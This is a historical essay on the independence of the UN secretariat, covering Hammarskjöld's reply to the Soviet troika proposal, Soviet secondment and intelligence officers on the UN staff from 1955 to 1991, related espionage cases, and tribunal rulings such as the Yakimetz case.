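Hammarskjöld agreed that everyone has loyalties but rejected the Soviet conclusion that officials therefore cannot act neutrally. Nobody asks international officials to be without sympathies or ideals, he said, but they must know their own reactions and keep them from influencing what they do, which is also a judge's professional duty. At a press conference two weeks later he said that "there is no neutral man" but that there is "neutral action by the right kind of man".

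Hammarskjöld added a condition in his annual report that August, writing that anyone of integrity can act in an exclusively international spirit if they are "not subjected to undue pressures". His claim was about officials whom governments leave alone, but governments did pressure some of his staff.

Hammarskjöld also thought that his critics used "neutrality" in two senses. The first was that an official should never take a position on a political dispute. The League's secretariat had come close to this, but Article 98 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council and the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General political tasks, and Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Council. An official who refused all controversial work would be failing to do the job. The second sense was that national interests and ideologies should not influence how an official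 does the work. Hammarskjöld regarded this as a basic obligation.

Hammarskjöld answered the troika proposal without naming it. He noted that the San Francisco conference had rejected a plan for governments to elect deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General, because the deputies would answer to the bodies that elected them. It had also rejected a "Cabinet system" of shared responsibility. He added that the Charter's call for wide geographical recruitment had never meant ideological representation. This is good evidence that the troika conflicted with the Charter, but Khrushchev was proposing to change the system and could have replied that the founders had chosen badly.

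### Staff on loan

Hammarskjöld conceded the most to his critics on secondment. He quoted the Preparatory Commission's view that officials on temporary loan, whose future depended on their governments, could not be expected to put the international interest fully first.

Some governments wanted to make such loans the normal way of staffing the UN. Hammarskjöld objected that this would produce an "intergovernmental" secretariat of national officials on assignment. He accepted a reasonable number of them, since governments could supply diplomatic and technical experience for particular tasks, and he said that those who kept to their obligations did valuable work. But he advised against giving them assignments in which their nationality might embarrass them or the parties to a dispute. He thought the secretariat would be seriously strained if short-term officials made up more than about a third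 of it, but he did not explain the figure.

This part of the lecture helps to explain why the two sides found each other so hard to believe. The Soviet Union lent its citizens to the secretariat instead of releasing them for careers there, and Hammarskjöld himself said that such officials would find it hardest to act independently. Soviet leaders who judged the whole staff by the people they had sent would have seen little neutral action.

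### A vague mandate

The Congo was the hardest test of Hammarskjöld's view. Governments often agree on a resolution only because it is vague, and then disagree about what it requires. A civil servant would usually ask the political authorities to decide. Hammarskjöld repeatedly went back to the Security Council, but he pointed out that it often could not reach a majority for any answer. He thought he still had to act, because the original resolution remained in force.

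Hammarskjöld described several ways to reduce the role of personal judgment. The Secretary-General could look to earlier decisions, the Charter and general principles of law, report fully to the Council and the Assembly, and consult governments privately through their missions in New York. He also had an advisory committee on the Congo, whose members represented the governments most directly involved and held differing political positions. He admitted that these measures would still leave enough discretion to expose the secretariat to accusations of bias.

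The Security Council had told Hammarskjöld to consult "the Government" of the Congo, but by September 1960 two men each claimed to be the government. Dealing with either meant taking a side. Closing the airport to both was even-handed in form, but it would hurt whichever man most needed to fly in supporters.

Khrushchev thought the UN troops were there to defend the government that had invited them, which to him meant Lumumba's. Hammarskjöld read their mandate much more narrowly. In a later General Assembly debate, a speaker quoted him as saying that nobody had given the force a mandate for military initiative. The speaker noted that some delegations disagreed.

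An honest official could have adopted either reading. Integrity can keep an official from choosing an interpretation because it suits a particular country, but it does not settle which interpretation is correct, and it gives the losing side no way to check the official's motives. The comparison with judges is weakest here, because a judge usually has detailed law to apply and a higher court to correct mistakes, whereas Hammarskjöld had one paragraph of a resolution and a Council that could not agree. He said that the British model of a non-political civil service depended on a higher authority able to take the political decisions.

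The lecture therefore refutes the claim that loyalties always decide conduct, since people do act against their own preferences. It does not show that governments can recognise neutral action when they see it. The advisory committee was probably Hammarskjöld's best answer to that problem, because it let governments with opposing views hear his reasons and raise objections, but gave none of them a veto.

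The troika would have handled the case differently, though not obviously better. Nasser complained to Khrushchev that after the 1956 war, UN commanders in Egypt had at first refused to let Egyptian planes use an airfield in Sinai. Khrushchev replied that socialist and neutral colleagues of Hammarskjöld would never have allowed the refusal. In the Congo, such colleagues might have stopped the UN from closing the airport. But the UN already had troops in the country, and if its three heads could not agree on orders, the commanders there would have had to decide for themselves.

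### The case for balance between blocs

The best version of the Soviet complaint does not depend on any theory of human nature, and Khrushchev came close to it in talking to Nasser. He said that America would never tolerate a Secretary-General who acted in the interests of the socialist countries, and asked why Moscow should tolerate the reverse. He then asked whether Nasser would agree to be elected as a communist general secretary, and answered for him that of course he would not.

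This argument concerns selection. Governments prefer candidates whose honest judgment they expect to like. A Secretary-General who takes no instructions from anyone may still read the law and weigh the facts much as a Western lawyer would, and the West will then benefit from honest decisions. Hammarskjöld's defence of personal integrity does not address this point.

The make-up of the staff supported the complaint. Both Secretaries-General so far had been Scandinavian. Americans had made up nearly half of the headquarters staff in 1953, and Washington was still screening American staff for loyalty in 1960. Andrew Cordier, an American, was in charge of the operation when UN troops closed the airport and the radio station in Leopoldville. At Oxford, Hammarskjöld said that the UN had come out of the American investigations with its independence affirmed. This was generous, given Trygve Lie's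 secret arrangement with the State Department, and a Soviet official had no reason to accept it.

Nasser was no friend of the West, but he gave the complaint some support that did not simply repeat the Soviet line. He told Khrushchev that UN personnel in the Congo had mostly acted in favour of Western countries, and that Egyptian troops there had refused an order to fire on Congolese soldiers at the airfield. He thought results depended on the powers that governments gave the Secretary-General and on the people who carried out the decisions. He did not endorse the troika in the conversation, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, joked that they still had to convince Nasser's foreign minister.

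Khrushchev's best reason for wanting a veto was disarmament. Both sides had proposed an international armed force to follow disarmament, and he asked who would command it. He told Nasser it was better to live with the threat of missiles than with international troops under American command. A great power considering giving up its weapons can reasonably ask for more protection than one official's good character.

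One serious reply to the Soviet claim is that Moscow could veto the choice of Secretary-General, and Hammarskjöld held the post only because it had not vetoed him. Another is that the troika went much further than the complaint about staffing required. If there were too many Westerners, the obvious remedy was to recruit more people from socialist and newly independent countries, which Article 101 already encouraged. Three heads with vetoes would have given the blocs control over every decision, including those on which no official had shown bias.

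### U Thant and the end of the troika

Hammarskjöld died in an air crash in Northern Rhodesia on 18 September 1961, while on a mission connected with the Congo. His death forced both sides to bargain, because someone had to run the secretariat. Time's *The Speeches* reported that the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, at one point talked about a four-member body with two neutral members.

On 1 October Moscow published a more modest plan. One person would head the secretariat until April 1963, when Hammarskjöld's term would have ended, with three deputies from the United States, the Soviet Union and an Asian or African country. According to Papers Past's *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*, the Soviet delegation said the deputies would have no veto, but that the head must work with them daily and seek their agreement on major questions. American delegates suspected that Moscow might later interpret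 the need to seek agreement as a veto. They also opposed having the Assembly impose assistants on the Secretary-General or having assistants represent power blocs.

By then the argument was mostly about numbers and wording. Time reported that the Russians wanted three assistants whom the Secretary-General would have to consult on every issue, while the Americans would accept five if consulting them was not compulsory. Kennedy gave Gromyko a copy of a Russian fable in which a swan, a pike and a crayfish try to pull a cart together and fail to move it.

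In November 1961 the General Assembly appointed U Thant, the Burmese delegate, to serve out Hammarskjöld's term. He said he would consult several under-secretaries as his principal advisers, among them the American Ralph Bunche and the Soviet official Georgy Arkadev, but he alone held the office and none of them could overrule him. Moscow kept its veto over the choice of Secretary-General because the appointment went through the Security Council, as usual. The United States had backed a plan for the Assembly to choose alone.

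The Soviet Union boycotted Hammarskjöld for the last year of his life but was willing to deal with his successor, U Thant. Khrushchev later received Thant in the Soviet Union to discuss the UN's problems, according to a Wilson Center record.

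## Soviet secondment and intelligence officers in the UN, 1955 to 1991

The Soviet Union had placed only a few officials on the UN staff before 1954, because it considered the organisation pro-American and feared that citizens who became international civil servants would defect. In 1955 Khrushchev saw that decolonisation would bring in many new member states and change the UN's character, and he demanded a fairer share of posts. His government began sending more Soviet citizens to work in the secretariat years before he told the General Assembly that the secretariat served the West. By 1984 about 1,000 Soviet and East European citizens worked in the UN system, ten times as many as in 1959, according to the CIA's *Soviets in the UN System* (1984).

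The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) describes in detail how Moscow chose and controlled its nationals on the UN staff. It is a rival's account, prepared by American intelligence agencies and published in May 1985, when senators were already trying to restrict the travel of Soviet UN staff. It seldom gives its evidence, some of which came from defectors. But the Soviet ambassador in Washington had confirmed one important part of it in 1978, when he argued that two UN officials had immunity because they had kept their Soviet diplomatic rank.

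### Keeping posts with temporary staff

Nearly all the Soviet officials were on secondment. In September 1985, 442 of the UN's 446 Soviet employees had fixed-term contracts, according to Lichenstein's *By Breaking the Rules, Moscow Keeps a Tight Grip on the U.N.* (1986), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute. Across the secretariat, about 30 per cent of staff had such contracts.

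The rules on geographical distribution helped Moscow keep its posts even though it relied on temporary staff. Each post fell vacant every few years, and the Secretary-General could then give it to someone from another country. But in June 1985 the Soviet target range was 175 to 237 professional posts, and Soviet citizens held 176, so two departures would have left the country underrepresented. The General Assembly's 1980 resolution against reserving posts for any one state made an exception that let the Secretary-General replace a departing official with a compatriot if a country that mostly used fixed-term contracts would otherwise lose representation. The Soviet Union could appeal to this exception almost every time someone left.

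Lichenstein thought that Moscow kept its numbers low on purpose, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed. The exception also had a legitimate use, because small countries with few specialists often could not spare them for a whole career.

The committee counted 773 Soviet citizens in the UN and related organisations in 1984.

| Organisation | Soviet staff |
|---|---|
| United Nations (New York, Geneva, Vienna, Nairobi and elsewhere) | 469 |
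| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 69 |
| UNESCO | 59 |
| World Health Organization | 51 |
| International Labour Organization | 43 |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | 20 |
| World Meteorological Organization | 17 |
| International Telecommunication Union | 11 |
| Eight other bodies, each with fewer than ten | 34 |
| Total | 773 |

Soviet officials were most numerous where they had access to politics or technology. The CIA found none in the UN's refugee agency, the Food and Agriculture Organization or the World Bank.

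### Selection in Moscow

Soviet citizens did not apply to the UN themselves. The Foreign Ministry found out which posts were coming free, told other ministries and collected their nominations. The largest group of candidates came from its own staff. A second group came from the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, and the GRU, the military intelligence agency. Specialised ministries also sent people, such as doctors for the World Health Organization. The KGB invented career histories for its officers and staffed the UN's information office in Moscow, which handled the applications.

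The KGB then investigated each candidate's background, and the Foreign Ministry sent the papers to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. The committee's department for personnel abroad screened the candidates again, and the Central Committee had to approve every one. The nomination for the most senior Soviet post, that of an under-secretary-general in New York, went to the Politburo, the party's top leadership.

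The system was less orderly in practice. Ministries came to treat particular UN jobs as their own, and ambassadors pushed their protégés. In 1983 three children of senior Foreign Ministry officials were working in the secretariat in New York. U Thant made Viktor Lesiovskiy, a KGB officer, his assistant, and the KGB then won the right, over the Foreign Ministry's objections, to nominate Lesiovskiy's successor.

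The Secretary-General still made each appointment, as Article 101 requires, but chose only from candidates the Soviet government had put forward. In practice, this gave Moscow the say over its citizens' appointments that Yugoslavia had failed to get written into the rules in 1945.

### Supervision by the Soviet mission

A new Soviet official reported to the Soviet mission, the delegation's permanent office, before starting work at the UN. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the mission acted as these officials' real employer. Its diplomats worked in sections that matched the UN's committees and departments. The diplomats instructed the officials who worked in the same field, reviewed their UN work and gave them tasks for the mission, such as drafting parts of its cables using UN libraries.

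Every official also belonged to a party group, whose secretary passed on the Central Committee's decisions and made sure members used their UN jobs to promote those decisions. A KGB security officer watched everyone for signs of disloyalty, with informants in the various offices. Officials had to report every contact with a foreigner, including ordinary work meetings. To save paperwork, they avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's restaurants and coffee shops.

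Intelligence officers had a separate chain of command under the Resident, the head of the KGB's local station, who communicated directly with Moscow. The KGB liked to make one of its officers the second most senior Soviet in a UN office, where he could excuse other intelligence officers from their UN duties. Soviet supervisors outside the KGB knew little about what the intelligence officers did and had no authority over them. The largest group of Soviet staff in New York worked in the conference department, where Soviet translators sat together in a Russian section. Their Soviet supervisors could release KGB officers for what people at the UN called their "other work".

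The mission and the party committee wrote the appraisals on which an official's career depended, while the KGB and the GRU appraised their own officers. Officials also wrote annual reports estimating how valuable their UN posts were to the Soviet operation, and the Foreign Ministry used these reports to plan future placements.

*Moscow's U.N. Outpost* (Pilon and Levchenko, 1983), another Heritage Foundation paper, quotes a former Soviet UN employee as saying that an official who neglected UN work risked at most a reprimand from the Secretary-General, but one who disobeyed a section head in the Soviet mission was "a dead man". Allowing for some exaggeration, this account describes a dependence on Moscow that the UN could do little to offset. The UN could punish Soviet officials for misconduct, but it could not offer them a career if they defied Moscow.

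### The surrender of salaries

The UN pays its staff well partly so that they need nothing from their governments. Soviet officials had to hand their whole UN salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission. The clerk gave them back what a diplomat of the same rank at the mission earned, plus 10 per cent, and a housing allowance that usually did not cover the rent. When they left the UN, they also gave up their pension contributions.

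According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, this brought the Soviet government about $20 million a year in hard currency, or roughly $26,000 for each of the 773 officials. Other member states paid about 90 per cent of the salaries through their contributions to the UN, and so subsidised the Soviet missions.

The practice began in the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that young graduates in international organisations earned three times his salary and were buying Western cars. His colleagues on the Central Committee supported him.

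Western governments also interfered with UN pay, but by adding to it. In *Spying at the U.N.*, a New York Times article, Sciolino (1985) reported that West Germany and Japan topped up the salaries of employees they had lent to the UN, although its rules forbid staff to accept outside pay. The American government made up any loss when its employees came back. Sciolino found no evidence that the subsidised officials consciously served their governments, but many in the secretariat thought the practice set a bad precedent. A top-up gives an official a reason to be grateful to a government, but the Soviet system went further by taking away the independent income that might have let an official refuse an instruction.

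### What officials did with their posts

The most routine benefit to the Soviet Union was early warning. Soviet officials in the secretariat showed their work to the Soviet mission, so its diplomats knew what the secretariat was preparing and could intervene before it settled on a recommendation. Soviet staff in the conference department gave the diplomats advance copies of speeches that were meant for the interpreters. Others passed internal budget figures to the Soviet delegate on the Assembly's budget committee.

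Officials also influenced documents and procedure. The United States protested that a paper for a 1983 UN trade and development conference compared Soviet and Western aid unfairly. During a debate on the Congo in January 1962, the Soviet under-secretary-general passed five pencilled notes to Valerian Zorin, the Soviet delegate. Other delegates complained that this was highly improper.

By 1978, Swiss and French schoolchildren had held a mock General Assembly in the UN's Geneva building every year for 25 years. That year, a boy representing the United Arab Emirates proposed removing the Ukrainian and Byelorussian seats because they gave Moscow three votes, and the motion passed. The Soviet ambassador demanded that the director of the building stop the event. The director explained that the event did not commit the UN to anything, but the UN's head of conference services, a Soviet national,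 had the doors locked the next morning without consulting him. The incident shows a UN official using his authority to settle a Soviet grievance.

Control of UN personnel offices let Soviet officials find jobs for their agents and block the promotion of colleagues who refused to cooperate. One of these officials, Gely Dneprovsky, became head of personnel in Geneva in 1978. He locally hired people from the Soviet Union and its allies on temporary contracts, which did not need New York's approval, and they could then apply for permanent vacancies as internal candidates. Staff files also recorded debts, marital trouble and disputes at work, which helped the KGB pick out people it might recruit.

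Foreign diplomats were easier to recruit in New York or Geneva, where long conversations with a Soviet official attracted less suspicion than in their home capitals. The Norwegian diplomat Arne Treholt, whom prosecutors accused of passing NATO secrets to the Soviet Union, met his KGB contact in the UN library.

UN staff could also travel around the United States without the permits that Soviet diplomats needed, and their identity cards did not show their nationality. Kirill Chekotillo, a GRU officer who worked for the Soviet under-secretary-general, visited American research institutes and collected information about oceanographic research. He resigned and went home after the US government complained to the Secretary-General. Other Soviet staff photocopied technical literature on UN machines and shipped it to Moscow in boxes at the UN's expense. Much of this material was available in public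 libraries, but Soviet officials had sworn not to work for their government.

### Arkady Shevchenko

The best-known witness to the system is Arkady Shevchenko, who advised the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, before becoming UN Under-Secretary-General for Political and Security Council Affairs in 1973. The great powers had agreed in 1946 that a Soviet citizen would hold this post. Shevchenko defected to the United States in April 1978 and published a memoir, *Breaking with Moscow*, in 1985.

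Shevchenko wrote that Soviet candidates for UN posts first had to promise to use the job in the interests of the Soviet Union, so every one of them who took the UN oath "must commit perjury". According to Sciolino, he often went to the morning briefing at the Soviet mission, where he received explicit instructions. His tasks included getting Soviet propaganda into secretariat reports. *At United Nations, a Haven of Soviet Spies* (U.S. News & World Report, 1985) describes finding jobs for intelligence agents as another important duty. UN officials who had known him told Sciolino that his book held few surprises, because it had long been an open secret that Soviet-bloc staff owed their first allegiance to their governments.

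For part of this time Shevchenko was also working for the CIA. When he told the Americans he wanted to defect, they asked him to stay in his post and pass on information about Soviet policy and UN business. The Kirkus review of *Breaking with Moscow* says this arrangement lasted about three years, while The New York Review of Books suggests it began as early as 1973. Shevchenko said he agreed partly because the CIA could have exposed him to the KGB if he had refused.

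The United States thus used one of the UN's most senior officials as a secret source while complaining that the Soviet Union did the same. Article 100 makes no exception for a good cause, and Shevchenko was secretly serving both governments, which his oath forbade. Many people would still defend this as spying on a dictatorship, and much of what he reported did concern Soviet policy. His double role also affects his value as a witness. He knew the system from the inside, but by the time he described it in public, he depended on American protection and had good reason to tell Americans what they expected to hear.

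Shevchenko's defection raised the question of whether a Soviet official who broke with his government could keep his UN post. According to the press report *Shevchenko row threatens to involve U.N. Secretariat*, his lawyer said in April 1978 that he wanted to keep his job. If he answered only to the UN, his quarrel with Moscow was no reason to remove him, but everyone understood that the post was for a Soviet nominee. He left in June, and another Soviet official succeeded him. The same question arose in the 1980s when Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official, broke with his government while on secondment.

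### The arrests of 1978 and 1986

A month after Shevchenko's defection, the FBI arrested three Soviet citizens in New Jersey at a place where a US Navy officer working with American investigators was due to leave secret material. One of them, Vladimir Zinyakin, belonged to the Soviet mission. He had diplomatic immunity, so the United States could only expel him, according to the Naval Investigative Service Command's *Espionage* (1989). The other two, Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, worked for the UN.

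The charges against Enger and Chernyayev included obtaining film of a confidential navy report on anti-submarine warfare. Enger was a political affairs officer in the department that Shevchenko had just left. Chernyayev worked in the personnel office, where his section ran training and recruitment examinations. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, claimed immunity for both. He wrote that they held the Soviet diplomatic rank of second secretary, that his government had made their services available to the UN, and that the secretariat had known all along that they kept their rank.

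In *United States v. Enger* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected the two men's claim to immunity. American law protected UN staff only for acts performed as part of their official duties, which did not include espionage. A rank that Moscow alone had conferred could not make the men diplomats in the United States, because neither had represented the Soviet Union there. A court in New York had reached the same conclusion in 1963 about Ivan Egorov, another Soviet official in the UN's personnel office.

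The judge also gave a practical reason. The United States let the UN choose its staff without American approval in return for limits on their immunity. If every UN official above clerical level had full immunity, a hostile government could place saboteurs on the staff, knowing that nobody could prosecute them.

A jury convicted the two men, and each received a 50-year sentence, as JTA's *A Special Day of Joy* reported. They had served very little of their sentences when President Carter commuted them on 27 April 1979. In exchange, the Soviet Union released five prisoners, including the human rights activist Alexander Ginzburg.

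Gennady Zakharov was a physicist who had come to the UN's centre for science and technology from the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology. According to The New York Times' *Behind Spy Arrest of Russian* (1986), he approached a student at Queens College in New York in April 1983. The student told the FBI, which enlisted him as a double agent. For two years Zakharov paid the student to steal unclassified microfiche on computers, robotics and artificial intelligence from libraries. After the student took a job with a manufacturer of parts for military aircraft engines, Zakharov began to ask for company documents. The FBI arrested Zakharov on 23 August 1986, after he had allegedly paid $1,000 for classified material.

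Zakharov had no immunity for any of this, and American officials thought that using him as a spy broke an unwritten rule. Soviet UN staff normally looked for possible sources and left the exchange of secrets to diplomats, whom the United States could not prosecute. Officials in Washington told the newspaper that they had wanted to confront Moscow over using the UN for spying. They also judged Zakharov a minor operative whom they could not turn into a double agent.

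A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow, which threatened a planned meeting between President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Moscow freed Daniloff on 29 September. The next day Zakharov pleaded no contest, received five years' probation and flew home, still insisting that he was not a spy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Impasse Ends*. The Soviet government also agreed to let the dissident Yuri Orlov emigrate.

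The courts applied the law on immunity consistently, but both governments treated the convicted men as prisoners to exchange. The prosecutions dealt only with the theft of secrets. An official who let the Soviet mission edit a UN report broke the UN oath but no American law, and only the UN could have disciplined that official.

### How many were intelligence officers

American estimates of the share of spies in particular groups of UN staff ranged from a quarter to more than half. The estimates came from different people, and the groups they covered often differed. The highest of the FBI's estimates appeared in the Heritage Foundation's *Four Steps for Halting U.N.-Based Spying Against the United States* (1986).

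| Who made the estimate | Where it appeared | Whom it covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Soviet citizens in the secretariat | About a quarter were intelligence officers |
| FBI | Pilon and Levchenko | Soviet UN employees | About 30 per cent were KGB officers |
| FBI | U.S. News & World Report | About 1,500 Soviet, East European and Cuban citizens at the UN | 500 were full-time operatives |
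| FBI | Heritage Foundation | About 1,200 Soviet-bloc citizens on the UN staff and in the missions | At least a third, and probably over half, engaged in espionage |
| Shevchenko | Pilon and Levchenko | Communist-bloc citizens in the secretariat | Over a third were officers of their secret police |
| Shevchenko | Sciolino | Soviet citizens in the secretariat | At least half were intelligence agents |

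Some of the differences disappear once the groups are separated. An intelligence officer in a mission does not break Article 100, so we learn little about the secretariat by including the missions. People who "engaged in espionage" might also include co-opted officials, who were not intelligence officers but carried out tasks for an intelligence service.

It is unclear which employees the Senate committee's figure of a quarter covers. Senator William Roth applied it to a total of about 800 Soviet employees to get 200 spies. A UN spokesman replied that the UN had employed only 427 Soviet citizens the previous September, but conceded that Roth's total might be right if it included agencies such as UNESCO, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say*. A quarter of 427 is about 107.

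Nobody published a method for these estimates that an outsider could check. The two lowest, a quarter and about 30 per cent, are probably the safest, since they cover Soviet UN employees and count only intelligence officers. The exact share mattered less to other officials than the newspapers implied. Every Soviet official had to answer the KGB's requests, so colleagues deciding what to show a Soviet official gained little from knowing that the official was not a KGB officer.

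### How much influence the evidence shows

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union was "effectively using" the secretariat in its foreign relations. The strongest evidence of this concerns the drafting of papers, the selection of news, and delays. Besides the 1983 aid paper, Pilon and Levchenko describe a 1976 study of the world economy. Two American economists who had worked on it complained that Stanislav Menshikov, a Soviet assistant director in the secretariat, had altered their figures. The altered figures showed faster growth if the world adopted the economic reforms that developing countries wanted. In 1984 a Soviet-run news summary for staff and delegations used American newspapers selectively to suggest that President Reagan's arms control proposals were electioneering.

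A more serious complaint concerned an inquiry, begun in 1981, into American charges that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Vyacheslav Ustinov, the Soviet under-secretary-general, oversaw the inquiry, and Pilon and Levchenko accuse him of stalling it for months. The CIA also believed that a Soviet official had sidetracked it. The charges were disputed, so the delay does not prove that the inquiry would have confirmed them, but an official from the accused state should not have been in charge.

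There is much less evidence that Soviet officials changed what the UN decided. The CIA, citing academic studies, reported that other member states had created offices to bypass the department Moscow controlled, and that this had "effectively neutralized" the department's use as a channel for Soviet influence on the Security Council. Non-aligned states voted with the Soviet Union in the General Assembly about 85 per cent of the time by Pilon and Levchenko's count, but governments cast those votes and had their own reasons, such as opposition to colonial rule. The Senate committee itself said the help that Soviet staff gave their delegates at meetings provided "small but significant advantages".

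Officials from other countries also helped their governments. An unnamed Western ambassador told Sciolino that everybody tried to get posts for their own nationals, and that it was natural for these people to report what was happening at the UN. The Soviet practice differed in that it was compulsory and covered nearly every Soviet citizen on the staff.

Brian Urquhart, a British under-secretary-general with 39 years at the UN, said that the idea of an international civil service worked "to a surprisingly large extent" despite Shevchenko's revelations. The UN carried on its work by bypassing the Soviet-led department, which supports him up to a point. But it had to keep a large political department that many members would not trust with anything sensitive, and even the honest officials there became much less useful.

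### American limits on staff and missions

In 1985 Congress extended the travel limits on Soviet diplomats to some UN staff. The rule covered about 500 New York-based officials from the Soviet Union, Afghanistan, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Vietnam, and required controls on their travel beyond 25 miles from headquarters. Ralph Zacklin, a senior UN legal officer, had warned that the UN would regard such a limit as violating its 1947 agreement with the United States.

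The UN had a good point, since the limits were based on nationality, not conduct, and gave officials of the same grade different freedoms. The United States replied that Moscow already treated its nationals on the staff as government employees. This was a fair description of Soviet staff, but it did not follow that every official from the other five countries worked under the same system.

The travel limits were also loose. Dewey (1986) noted in *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* that Soviet personnel had to give only 48 hours' notice of a trip and that the United States usually allowed it.

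On 7 March 1986 the United States ordered the Soviet, Ukrainian and Byelorussian missions to the UN to shrink from a total of 275 people to 170 by April 1988. It said the three missions engaged in espionage and were larger than the next two biggest missions combined. Their members were delegates, not UN officials, but they included the diplomats who supervised the Soviet officials at the UN, so the cut was also a way to weaken that supervision.

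The two sides argued about the order in a UN committee. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1986), the Soviet delegate said that only member states could decide the size of their missions. He added that the United States could draw on its whole government, while his mission needed its own technical, security and administrative staff. The American delegate answered that no host had to accept a mission of unlimited size.

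The UN's Legal Counsel took a position between them. He found no earlier case of a host state ordering such a cut. He said a mission should be no larger than was "reasonable and normal", but that the host could not decide alone what that meant. The governments and the Secretary-General therefore had to consult. Britain defended the American order as not arbitrary, while France and Canada accepted that missions had limits and called for talks.

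In September, less than four weeks after Zakharov's arrest, the United States demanded that 25 members of the Soviet mission leave. The Soviet delegate complained that the United States had refused the Secretary-General's offer to mediate and that his mission already had fewer staff than the American ceiling allowed. The committee could only urge the parties to consult. As with the loyalty investigations of the 1950s, the UN could object on legal grounds but could not force its host to comply.

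### Gorbachev and the Soviet collapse

The arrests and expulsions of 1986 took place under Gorbachev, who had come to power in March 1985. His government changed its policy towards the UN later, and in 1988 it announced that Soviet citizens could accept permanent UN contracts, a change Western governments had long demanded.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, three years after this announcement. By then the Central Committee and the KGB were gone, along with the party's approval of candidates, the party groups and the old security officers. Russia took over the Soviet seat at the UN and kept its own intelligence services, including the GRU. The Soviet Union ended too soon after the announcement to tell whether career contracts would have made its citizens on the UN staff independent.

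## Tribunal rulings on seconded staff, 1964 to 1990

Soviet citizens usually worked for the UN on loan, and their government expected to decide when they came home. The law was less clear about who could decide this. Article 100 of the UN Charter suggests that a government has no say over whether its citizen stays on the staff, but a government that lends an employee for two years can reasonably expect the UN to keep to that agreement. Between 1964 and 1990 the UN Administrative Tribunal had to reconcile these two principles.

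### When a secondment is valid

The tribunal's answer was that a government has a say only if the official is really on loan. It defined a loan in the *Higgins* case of 1964 and spelled out the consequences in the *Levcik* case of 1974. It later quoted both rulings in the United Nations Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* (1990). Together they set four conditions:

1. The official has left a job at home for a time and has the right to go back to it.
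2. The official keeps the right to promotion and retirement benefits in that job.
3. The competent authorities have put the arrangement in writing, including how long it lasts.
4. The organisation, the government and the official have all agreed to it.

If these conditions hold, the Secretary-General must take the government's decision into account. Otherwise, he "cannot legally invoke a decision of a Government to justify his own action" on the official's employment. The test depends on documents and on whether the official has a job to go back to, not on the official's loyalty or the government's motives.

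The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which also hears cases from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reached a related result in the case of an official named Rosescu. The agency's director general had reversed an earlier decision. According to the United Nations' later summary of the ruling, he did so to comply with a member state's wishes and not in the agency's interest. Deference to a government is much harder to prove when an executive head gives no reasons than when he reverses himself on the record, as the case of Vladimir Yakimetz at the UN showed.

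### The Soviet official who asked for asylum

Yakimetz had worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974, and in November 1977 it offered him a five-year post checking Russian translations. The offer described him as on secondment from the Soviet government, but the letter of appointment he accepted did not mention secondment, and its space for special conditions contained the word "None". These documents are in the International Court of Justice's *Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*, a volume of the pleadings in his case.

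In 1981 he moved to the UN's programme planning office, where only one of more than 30 professional posts had gone to someone from a socialist country. The office had hesitated to take him because its work needed special training and therefore continuity. Its head, Assistant Secretary-General Hansen, tried him out on voluntary work after hours, was impressed, and asked for him as soon as a post opened.

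Hansen wanted to keep Yakimetz for two more years after his contract ended in December 1982. The Soviet mission replied that "for technical reasons" one year at a time was easier. The UN then asked for and got the mission's consent to one year, and this time the letter of appointment described Yakimetz as on secondment. By his own account, the mission told him that it had agreed to the extension only to hold the post for a Russian, and that he would be leaving by the middle of 1983. In January it told him to take a holiday in Moscow the following month and help prepare his replacement, whom it had already chosen. Hansen refused the leave because there was too much work.

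On 8 February 1983 Hansen wrote that he meant to ask for another extension. Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States the next day. On 10 February he resigned from all his Soviet government positions and assured the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, that he wanted to keep working for the UN.

The UN put him on special leave with full pay from 1 March and ten days later told him to stay out of its buildings. It gave him no reason, but two years later it told the International Court of Justice that he was at the centre of a controversy between two member states and that his presence might have disrupted the secretariat. Meanwhile, he continued his assignments elsewhere. The UN let him rejoin his office when it moved to rented rooms across the street that summer, and it also promoted him.

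### Every reasonable consideration

In December 1982 the General Assembly decided that officials with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts should receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. Yakimetz had just completed five years, which gave him a new argument for staying. In October 1983 he asked Hansen for an extension "or even better a career appointment", and Hansen promised to recommend an extension.

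On 23 November the personnel office told Yakimetz in one sentence that the UN did not intend to extend his contract. Nobody had consulted Hansen, who protested that this was extraordinary treatment for an officer with eleven years of excellent service. On 13 December Yakimetz appealed to the Secretary-General, quoting the Assembly's decision. The head of personnel's reply of 21 December became the main evidence in the case. It said that the Secretary-General had given "careful consideration" to the issues Yakimetz raised, but that, unlike "most staff members", he was on secondment and could expect no renewal "without the involvement of all the parties originally concerned". His contract expired on 26 December.

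UN officials then contradicted one another in public. On 4 January 1984 the Secretary-General's spokesman said that Yakimetz would receive every consideration if he applied for a post. The International Court of Justice's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987) reports that *The New York Times* the same day quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that Soviet consent was essential to an extension and that "the Soviets refused". Yakimetz applied for a career appointment on 9 January and never received an answer.

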